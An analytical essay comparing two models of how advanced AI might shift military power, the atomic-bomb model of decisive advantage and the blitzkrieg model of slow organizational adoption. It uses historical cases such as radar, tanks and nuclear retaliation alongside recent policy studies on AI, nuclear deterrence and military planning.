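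To test whether civilian industry matters, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Britain had a strong electrical industry and used it to build good military communications and intercept German messages. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Its army tried hard to make up for this by training scientists, paying for research and buying more electrical equipment than any other buyer in the country. Russia developed excellent electric mines, and its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. But Russian manufacturers relied on foreign suppliers for important components and could not replace those parts when the First World War cut off imports.

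In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a few Morse sets. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

Ding and Dafoe also compare Russia's submarines with Britain's, because submarines had few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. The gap between the two countries was much smaller in submarines than in electrical communications, which suggests that Russia's greater poverty or a backward military culture does not fully explain why it lagged in communications.

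But the submarine is an imperfect comparison, because it needed electric motors too, and Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' engines. Building a few good submarines is also easier than connecting an army of millions, whatever the technology. The Russian case supports the theory but doesn't prove it, and Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case is limited evidence.

Their theory conflicts with one part of Horowitz's. He expects civilian uses to make a technology cheaper for armed forces and so help it spread. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo is not the same as electrifying an army. Each is right about a different stage, because civilian markets can let almost any country buy the equipment while the engineers who know how to use it remain concentrated in a few.

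### Four features that separate the cases

The histories of the bomb, the tank and radar suggest four features that affect how much an armed force has to change.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Nuclear retaliation, 1960 | Tank, 1940 | Early-warning radar, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that produce the effect | One small group of bombers | Bomber wings, tankers, submarines and warning stations | Whole divisions and supporting aircraft | Radar stations, observers, controllers and squadrons |
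| Fit with existing forces | Very good | Partial: bombers fitted, missile submarines were new | Poor in armies built around infantry | Good for fighters, but a new control system was needed |
| Countermeasures | Almost none available to Japan | A surprise attack on the bases | Antitank guns, mines and deep defenses | Jamming and attacks on the stations |
| Other technologies needed | A long-range bomber, which existed | Light warheads, solid fuel and accurate navigation | Radios, trucks and bridging equipment | Telephones, radios and fast fighters |

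The number of units matters because every extra unit can fail or misunderstand the plan. If each unit does its part correctly 90 percent of the time, an operation that needs one unit works 90 percent of the time, but one that needs ten works only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Training that makes each unit 99 percent reliable would raise the ten-unit operation's success rate from 35 to about 90 percent, but the one-unit operation's only from 90 to 99 percent.

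A well-organized force can also succeed even if some of its units fail. If each of six river crossings has a one-in-six chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. This helps only if the army can quickly send other troops through the successful crossing, as the Germans did at Sedan.

How well an invention fits existing forces depends on their equipment, careers and beliefs. The bomb suited the air force in all three respects. The aircraft carrier suited the British navy's beliefs less well, since the navy at first saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot for battleships. Because these factors differ between countries, the same invention can demand more change from one armed force than from another. A single rating for each innovation doesn't capture that variation.

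Countermeasures can make an armed force reorganize again after the first change has worked, as Strategic Air Command had to once the Soviet Union could attack its bases.

Depending on other technologies mostly delays an invention's military use. This matters less if the other technology already exists, as the B-29 did for the atomic bomb. The dependence can also hide a failure of organization. An army whose tanks lack radios may blame its equipment for poor performance, even though its doctrine would not have let commanders use radios if they had them.

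### How long does the inventor have?

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these authors, shows how fielding can use up a lead in invention:

Usable window = (rival's invention date + rival's fielding time) − (leader's invention date + leader's fielding time)

The window in which only the leader has a usable force equals its head start in invention plus any advantage it has in fielding speed. In the nuclear model, both sides field the invention quickly, so the window is about as long as the head start. In the blitzkrieg model, the head start is small, so the difference in fielding time determines almost all of the window's length. If the leader takes longer than its rival to field the invention, and the difference exceeds its head start, the window is negative and the rival has the usable force first. Fielding time must include any reorganization needed for the invention to give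 a real advantage.

All figures in this table are approximate and in months. For the tank, the dates of first use in battle (September 1916 for Britain and March 1918 for Germany) replace the dates of invention.

| Inventor and rival | What counts as usable | Head start | Inventor's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb: United States and Soviet Union | Being able to drop a few bombs | 49.5 | 0.7 | 28 | +77 |
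| Bomb: United States and Soviet Union | For the United States, starting its planned atomic offensive; for the Soviet Union, dropping a few bombs in reply | 49.5 | 41.5 | 28 | +36 |
| Tank: Britain and Germany | Armored forces that can win a major battle against a strong army | 18 | 314 | 266 | −30 |

The first row ends in late 1951, when the Soviet Union could deliver only a few bombs. By this standard, the American advantage lasted more than six years, well over the 49 months of the atomic monopoly, because the Soviet Union also needed time to field its bomb. A large head start can make up for a delay in fielding. If the air force had waited until the Trinity test to start preparing its bombers, and had then needed eleven months, the advantage would still have lasted about 66 months.

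The second row gives the time in which the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union with little risk of atomic retaliation, assuming that American forces became ready at the end of 1948. This window is about three years, less than half as long as in the first row, because before then the stockpile was small and the bombers were not ready. Even an attack in that period might not have won the war.

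The tank calculation uses Germany's victory in May 1940 and Britain's at El Alamein in November 1942. Britain began 18 months ahead of Germany and finished 30 months behind. If Britain's victory over a weaker Italian army in the desert from December 1940 counts, it finished only seven months behind.

Britain's window was positive by a narrower standard, since it used its own tanks in battle 18 months before Germany did, but those tanks could not win the war. The formula does not measure how much power a usable invention provides. It also treats the rival's dates as fixed, although a rival that watches the leader may copy the invention or the reorganization much faster.

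### Few cases and disputed labels

The bomb, the tank, radar and electricity are only four cases. The four features come from some of them, so fitting these cases doesn't test the features. The aircraft carrier is a slightly better check because it needed many units, fitted badly into battleship navies and did require a lot of reorganization, but its outcome is already well known.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as a military innovation. Inkstick's *Unmaking modern strategy* quotes a 2022 definition by Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, a change in the conduct of warfare "designed to increase" a military community's power. A failed change can meet this definition, but many earlier scholars studied only changes that had improved results in battle. Rosen wrote that he had searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and found none. Ding and Dafoe note that an earlier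 survey by Horowitz and Pindyck, covering 60 cases from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity.

The standard for success is just as uncertain. The Yale Review criticizes Horowitz for setting the standard for adopting carriers so high that only the United States clearly meets it, although France also operates a capable carrier. With a lower standard, carriers would seem to have spread further and to need less organizational capital.

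British armor shows how much such choices can matter. In the *Introduction* to their book on military transformation, Stulberg, Salomone and Long ask why the British army struggled to build on its early innovations in tank warfare while Germany pulled ahead. Kuo, in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation can make an armed force worse, especially if the country has taken on more commitments than its resources can support and gives up proven capabilities to pay for new ones. Tuck (2023) describes Kuo's main example, the British army in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, whose radical doctrine relied too much on tanks and too little on cooperation with other troops. The British army can therefore be seen as having changed too little or as having changed too much in the wrong direction.

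Tuck also warns that hindsight tends to make the winner seem modern and the loser old-fashioned. The German army of the Second World War used more horses than the British army had in the First. By Horowitz's measure of experimentation, Britain would probably have looked like the future leader in armored warfare in 1927, when it was testing its Experimental Mechanized Force and Germany was forbidden to own a tank.

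## Why might advanced AI resemble the atomic bomb?

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb are mostly thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that the first country to control it could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, or invent weapons so quickly that the rival's forces would soon be obsolete. That country would gain power without first spending years on new training, doctrine and units.

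### Who expects a decisive advantage?

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought one project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how fast AI improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, the leading project will probably finish before any rival has begun, whereas several projects are likely to advance together if it takes decades. The argument is conditional, so it could be right even if nobody ever gains such an advantage.

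In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage". He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition beat Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. He adds that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

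The Gulf War supports his argument less than he suggests. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's best units had trained for years with their equipment. Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the new technology produced such lopsided losses only because Iraqi units also made serious mistakes.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoping for an "eternal 1991". Someone can have this goal without believing that the first successful laboratory will achieve it immediately.

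*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes more cautious claims than Aschenbrenner does. It says, for example, that AI "could" or "might" reveal the position of every missile submarine or make a missile defense that stops all retaliation. It suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is odd, because the Spanish relied heavily on local allies and smallpox helped them.

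RAND's Jim Mitre also treats a decisive weapon as only a possibility. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a list he had drawn up with his colleague Joel Predd. The first problem is a "wonder weapon" that would give the first country to get it a large advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind. The second is a broader shift in the balance of power, for which Mitre cites Horowitz's finding that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough. The list therefore includes both the nuclear and the blitzkrieg model. The remaining problems are amateurs who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that escape human control, and instability caused by the race itself.

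### Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a country destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones would sneak in to sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, with AI that can do most programming and routine office work but need not be superintelligent. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is most likely to succeed, because most nuclear weapons are then at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a few submarines are hidden at sea.

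| Step | What AI might contribute | What is physical |
|---|---|---|
| Find the submarines at sea | Picking faint signals out of sensor data | Sensors under water and in orbit |
| Destroy the weapons at known sites before they can be launched | Better guidance | Missiles close enough to arrive in under ten minutes |
| Delay the order to retaliate | Hacking and deception | Perhaps a strike on the leadership |
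| Shoot down whatever survives | Cheaper designs and faster tracking | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space |
| Finish before the rival adapts | Faster research and engineering | Factories, rocket launches and trained crews |

Hacking is the only important part of this plan that might need little new hardware. The rest depends on AI making the hardware much cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a shorter version of Pimpale's argument, suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by about 90%.

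Current missile defenses are far from able to stop a nuclear attack reliably. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, and the interceptors succeeded or failed independently, it would have a 37 percent chance of missing at least one warhead. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but the same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let about three through.

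### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). A disarming attack requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at nearly the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Simulations would rest on assumptions that might be badly wrong, and even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success.

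Wohlstetter had multiplied the chances that a retaliating force would overcome each obstacle. An attacker must similarly multiply its chances of destroying each weapon it targets. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, its chance of sinking all five is only 77 percent, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. The United States also used an untested design at Hiroshima, but if that bomb had failed to explode, no American city would have been destroyed as a result.

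Fearon adds that a defender can make the attack much harder, even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, disperse its launchers and move them at random. If AI let an attacker find submarines in the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A defender could also protect its command system against hacking by cutting more of it off from outside networks and relying on printed code tables.

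Nuclear weapons also don't have to travel by missile. Governments have failed to stop drug smuggling, so a country that feared a perfect missile defense might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses could not stop. Fearon also mentions the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields. That example also supports the opposing argument, because the drones hit long-range bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces.

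If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. He admits that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would overcome nuclear deterrence, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most pressing problems.

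### Could an attacker move faster than the defender?

Pimpale's best answer to this kind of argument is that a surprise attack would meet the defender's forces as they are, without the improvements the defender might have made. The submarines, for example, are not in Lake Superior today. The attacker could also miss a few weapons and rely on missile defense to stop them. If the defender did respond, an attacker with better AI could design an answer to each new countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side left its forces unchanged, but he expects the other side to react.

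Speed helps less if the countermeasures are cheap and simple. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, a country can hide mobile missiles with camouflage, tunnels and movement at night, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters of instruction for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as Dead Hand. AI would also help the side that is hiding. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that could imitate the sounds and other signs of a missile submarine, giving the attacker many false targets.

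Pimpale estimates that after gaining a large enough lead in AI, a country would need two to five years to build the necessary forces, much longer than the nuclear model allows for fielding. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so unless the lead grew much larger, China would have equally good AI for most of the construction period. Hiding 100,000 interceptors in orbit would also be difficult, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as a data center.

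I think Fearon's argument is more convincing than the opposing one when the defender has a large, varied arsenal and takes the threat seriously. His case is weaker for a country with a few submarines, poor intelligence and a government that reacts slowly. Even against such a country, the attacker would have to complete a huge construction program after its breakthrough in AI, whereas the Manhattan Project had built its factories before the bomb worked.

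### Doing years of weapons research in months

Superintelligence might not find a way to destroy nuclear weapons at once, but it could still speed up all military research. AI would first have to speed up its own development, turning a small lead into a large one, and then design better weapons. Both steps happen mostly on computers. After that, somebody must build and test prototypes, obtain materials, equip factories, and deliver the weapons to people or machines that can use them. Software weapons skip most of these physical steps, which is one reason AI hacking gets so much attention.

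Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Pimpale applies to research, shows why the physical steps matter so much. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *k* times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Suppose a weapon takes ten years, six for design and software and four for tests and production. If AI did the design and software 100 times faster, the weapon would take just over four years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below four.

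Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, so an AI that designed them instantly and for free would have saved little money. It might not have saved much time either, because the designers also had to wait for plutonium and enriched uranium. But a brilliant AI could also have helped with the factories that made these materials. The project tried several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best, and better advice at the start might have saved months.

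Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve the problem of physical work by solving robotics. Robots would then build more factories and more robots, speeding up production along with research. Fearon replies that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs production lines and many small decisions, over which people and organizations will disagree. An armed force then faces thousands more decisions before it can use the drones. Robots could do much of the work, but they would not settle disputes over budgets or who commands the swarm.

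Some research may speed up greatly before any of this happens. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports the researchers' estimate that a network of AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations on an algorithm for a few hundred dollars. They think national power may come to depend less on human expertise than on computing power and energy. A computer can check each variation of an algorithm quickly, but a new explosive or submarine hull needs slower and more expensive tests.

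AI research itself is probably the easiest kind to speed up, because most of its experiments run on computers and the company that builds a tool can start using it the same day. Pimpale notes that automated programming is already in wide use, and thinks a country with stronger AI may be able to improve it faster, which would widen its lead. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster.

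### What if leaders believe it anyway?

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he nevertheless warns that the race to develop it could cause a war. Leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage might attack its data centers, power supply or researchers before it can finish developing AGI.

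Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a false belief could do this. Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI project has a 10 percent chance of leading to the government's complete defeat, a loss it values at 100. An attack certain to stop the project would bring a loss of 6. The expected loss from waiting is 10, so the government prefers to attack. If the true chance is only 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 1, and attacking is a serious mistake.

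Governments have made this kind of mistake before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped persuade the United States to build its own, though Germany never came close to building one. But fear of a rival's bomb has not always led to an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Mueller adds that China might not want to attack American AI projects, because it could let American companies make the breakthrough, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

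Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief in a decisive advantage, which some use to justify a race to superintelligence, is a reason not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. A rival that assumes the same has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. A country could race safely only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. It seems unsafe to rely on any of these, since a project of this size would be hard to hide.

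Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack will keep the peace, because no country would try to dominate the others through AI if it expected them to sabotage its project. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to put data centers far from cities.

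RAND's Rideout strategy takes almost the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whichever country reaches AGI first. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them, but would not try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience over threats of preventive war, but would combine it with mutual restraint.

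The sabotage and Rideout strategies work against each other. Sabotage can deter a country only if its data centers stay vulnerable, while Rideout would protect them. Rideout is closer to Wohlstetter's advice in the 1950s, since it tries to make a surprise attack not worth attempting. It would also be useful even if the fears about superintelligence are exaggerated. But Mueller pointed out in 2025 that a country pays for most of this protection in advance, that the protection may slow the country's own AI research, and that an attacker can attack whatever remains unprotected.

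## Why might advanced AI resemble armored warfare?

By 1918 tanks, trucks and aircraft all ran on internal combustion engines, but a general with plenty of engines still had to work out how to fight with these machines. Michael Horowitz thinks AI is more like the engine than like a particular weapon. If he is right, the blitzkrieg model should fit AI better than the nuclear model.

### An enabling technology

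In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz described three broad military uses of AI. It can steer vehicles and aircraft, find useful information in video and other data, and help commanders run a battle. These uses affect different people, so an armed force could adopt one of them years before the others.

Horowitz argued that how quickly AI spreads depends on where its military versions come from and how much computing power they need. If civilian companies keep leading and armed forces can use much the same software, many countries will have it and first-mover advantages will be small. If the most important military versions come from secret defense research, or need computing power that only the richest countries can afford, the leaders will stay ahead longer. He was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, which does one task. Today's frontier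 models do many tasks, which makes them even more of a general-purpose technology.

If AI follows the pattern Ding and Dafoe expect of general-purpose technologies, its largest military effects will take decades and will favor countries with many engineers who can apply it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that he expects AI to change society much faster, perhaps in less than ten years. Armed forces could still mishandle a shorter transition.

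Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition". In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the American defense budget, too little for an arms race. In earlier military revolutions, he said, finding the best way to use a tank or an airplane mattered more than having the first or even the best one.

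Scharre also explains why AI might require a new kind of organization. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 people individually. Software might be able to coordinate 10,000 drones directly. He compares this to soccer with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which would need completely different tactics.

Scharre (2026) argues in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future") that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of advantage it once had in stealth and precision weapons. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Missiles did some of the worst damage, so the war is better evidence about the spread of cheap, accurate weapons than about frontier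 AI.

According to an AllMind AI summary of the same title, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that superintelligence is unlikely in the near term and that the United States should spread existing AI quickly through government and industry, as China does. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) quotes two analysts who make the same case: "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy." The advice could still be sound if the forecast is wrong, because a government that had superintelligence would also need to put it to use.

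Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre don't think a country has to choose between innovating in AI and integrating it into national security organizations. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count at least five races between the United States and China, including separate ones for innovation and integration. Chinese military thinkers also care about integration, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, call the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese army's term for transforming its forces with AI. But Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, found that neither the United States nor China had yet changed its military organizations because of AI.

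### What does automation depend on?

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) explains why armed forces may find AI harder to use than companies do. Commercial AI developed in peaceful markets, where companies had stable laws, plenty of data and many chances to train their systems. Wars are rare and unpredictable, and the enemy tries to hide or falsify data.

Lindsay also thinks people pay too much attention to the jobs AI could replace and too little to the work it creates. Just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter and jam, an army that automates some decisions may need more people to collect data, repair software and judge the results. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to add formal procedures to support it, and warns that the complexity could become unmanageable.

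His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defense against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make its software dependable. Engineers could not test it realistically, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Military programmers usually fix software problems in the field, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. They would have no time for such fixes in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

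Parnas's objection is strongest against plans for a disarming nuclear strike, where the system must also work the first time. It is much weaker against AI that plans supply convoys, because an army can tolerate some mistakes and correct them. In 2025 Lindsay was still skeptical of more ambitious claims, writing that excitement about AGI was "white hot, and that makes me suspicious" (Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). But his suspicion is not evidence that AI will fall short, and AI has improved a great deal since his 2023 article.

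Even software companies, which have good data and face no enemy, have trouble turning AI into results. In 2026, AI increased coding activity more than it increased the amount of software companies released. Suppose, for example, that a team writes 100 changes a month and its reviewers can check 120. If AI doubles the number of changes to 200, the team can still release only 120, a gain of 20 percent. To release the rest, it needs more reviewers, faster tests or a different way of dividing the work.

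An armed force has to satisfy more people than a software company does before it can use a new tool, including security officials, lawyers and commanders who will answer for failures. Software companies can also tell fairly quickly whether a product works, while an army may not find out until a war. But the gap at companies may shrink as AI takes over more of the checking, so it only shows how adoption has gone so far.

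### Could a perfect planner always win?

Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because a sensible enemy is unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to protect only one. The attack succeeds wherever the reserves are missing. If the defender decides where to send them by a secret coin toss, the attacker will win half the time, however intelligent it is.

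The attacker can do better by finding the defender's reserves or by moving before they can react. Germany did some of both in 1940. Its planners correctly expected the best Allied troops to go to Belgium, and its tanks moved faster than French headquarters could respond. AI might help with both, so good planning is still useful against an unpredictable enemy, though the unpredictability limits what it can achieve.

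Weisiger thinks attackers would still suffer heavy losses against a well-prepared defense, even if AI found the way through that minimized them. Defenders with their own AI might be even harder to defeat. He also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that an enemy would look for and exploit.

An enemy could attack the AI itself. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines attacks that disrupt, disable or manipulate military AI systems. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an enemy could use hacking, physical strikes or electronic interference against the data, the algorithms or the computers that run them. Radar operators in the Second World War had a similar problem when bombers dropped foil to confuse them.

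Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armed forces that use it well and those that don't. But much of the gain in speed would come before AGI, so being first to AGI would add less than people expect. This fits the blitzkrieg model well, since the worst-prepared armies would lose the most.

### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) asked how AI would change war if human brainpower no longer limited what armed forces could do. They also assumed a capable enemy that would adapt. They therefore assumed much of what supporters of the nuclear model claim about AI, but not that only one side would have it.

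| Competition | What AI could change | What the US military would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and quality | Cheaper and more capable uncrewed aircraft favor larger numbers | Aircraft it can afford to lose, some of which do not need runways |
| Hiding and finding | Computers combine sensor data faster, but also run better deceptions | More investment in decoys and AI tools for deception |
| Centralized and decentralized command | Headquarters and front-line units can both analyze more | Mission command, in which leaders set goals and local units choose how to reach them |
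| Cyber offense and defense | Better code could leave attackers fewer flaws in the long run | Networks that keep working after an attack |

The study's most striking numbers, on air combat, come from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its size. Size is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, combat power therefore grows with the square of a force's numbers but only linearly with its lethality.

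ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a fight between 300 jets and 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, roughly the advantage the German Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945. Each side's strength is the lethality of one aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft, so the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference. With 900 drones, the two sides would destroy each other.

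The drones could also be cheaper. Burdette and his colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be more than 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a robotic fighter for the J-20s to win. They treat the nine-to-one advantage of 1945 as probably about the most that either side could achieve against a capable rival.

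The cheaper swarm wins "every time", as ScienceBlog puts it, because the equations leave out chance. In the equations, all the aircraft also fight at once. If the 950 drones arrived in two equal waves, then by the same equations the jets would destroy both waves and have about 200 aircraft left. Without bases, communications and commanders that can bring it together, the larger force could waste its advantage, as the French did when the armored divisions they sent to Sedan never struck together.

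The study argues that hiding would remain possible even against a superintelligent AI, since no AI can analyze information it does not have. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse enemy sensors. It also notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. This offers less protection than it seems to, because a good approximate answer may be enough to find a tank, and the hardest cases may be uncommon in practice.

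The study's conclusion about command resembles the German practice that helped at Sedan. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. If the enemy jams the radio and a report never reaches headquarters, a faster computer there can't use it.

The study also warns against using AI to reinforce existing methods in the hope of an unbeatable first-mover advantage, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The US military has long preferred small numbers of very expensive weapons, so to buy large numbers of expendable aircraft it would have to change its beliefs as well as its budget. The study does not show that this change would succeed. Nobody has fought the war it describes, so its support for the blitzkrieg model comes from a conceptual framework and a simple combat model.

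### A tank could not write its own manual

A capable AI might draft a doctrine, test it in thousands of simulated battles, train officers and connect software that different companies built. The technology would then speed up its own adoption, which has no precedent in the historical cases. A tank could not help German officers develop the methods that panzer divisions later used.

AI already helps with planning. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Reviewers rated 97 percent of the AI's solutions viable, compared with 48 percent of the human planners' solutions. "Viable" meant that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, not that it would beat an enemy. The trial lasted only two weeks, and one participant called the results an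 "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

Military contractors promise much more. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that American war plans take two years to produce and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Their employer, Scale AI, is building software agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight and keep revising a plan as conditions changed. The company wants to sell this product, but even a modest version would let an armed force try new ideas more often than annual exercises allow.

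AI can also reduce the training people need. In the ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi said that some Ukrainian drone operators with AI guidance could become effective after about 30 minutes of training. If AI makes a weapon easier to use, an army may be able to adopt it without teaching thousands of people a difficult new skill.

AI also reaches most users through computers they already have, while a panzer division had to be supplied with tanks. In August 2026, for example, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. Updates can improve AI after it arrives, whereas Germany had to build new tanks to get much better armor and guns. But an update may also change how the software behaves, so users may have to test it again and relearn what they can trust it to do.

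Faster adoption helps the country that starts first only if AI saves it more time than it saves the rival. The usable window, as calculated for the bomb and the tank, equals the head start plus any advantage in fielding time. Suppose two countries each need 60 months to reorganize around AI, and one starts six months earlier. Its window is six months. If AI cuts only the leader's reorganization to 30 months, the window grows to 36. If AI also cuts the rival's to 30, the window returns to six. The leader therefore gains only if its AI is better at helping it reorganize, or if its armed forces are more willing to follow the AI's advice.

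### What would still take time?

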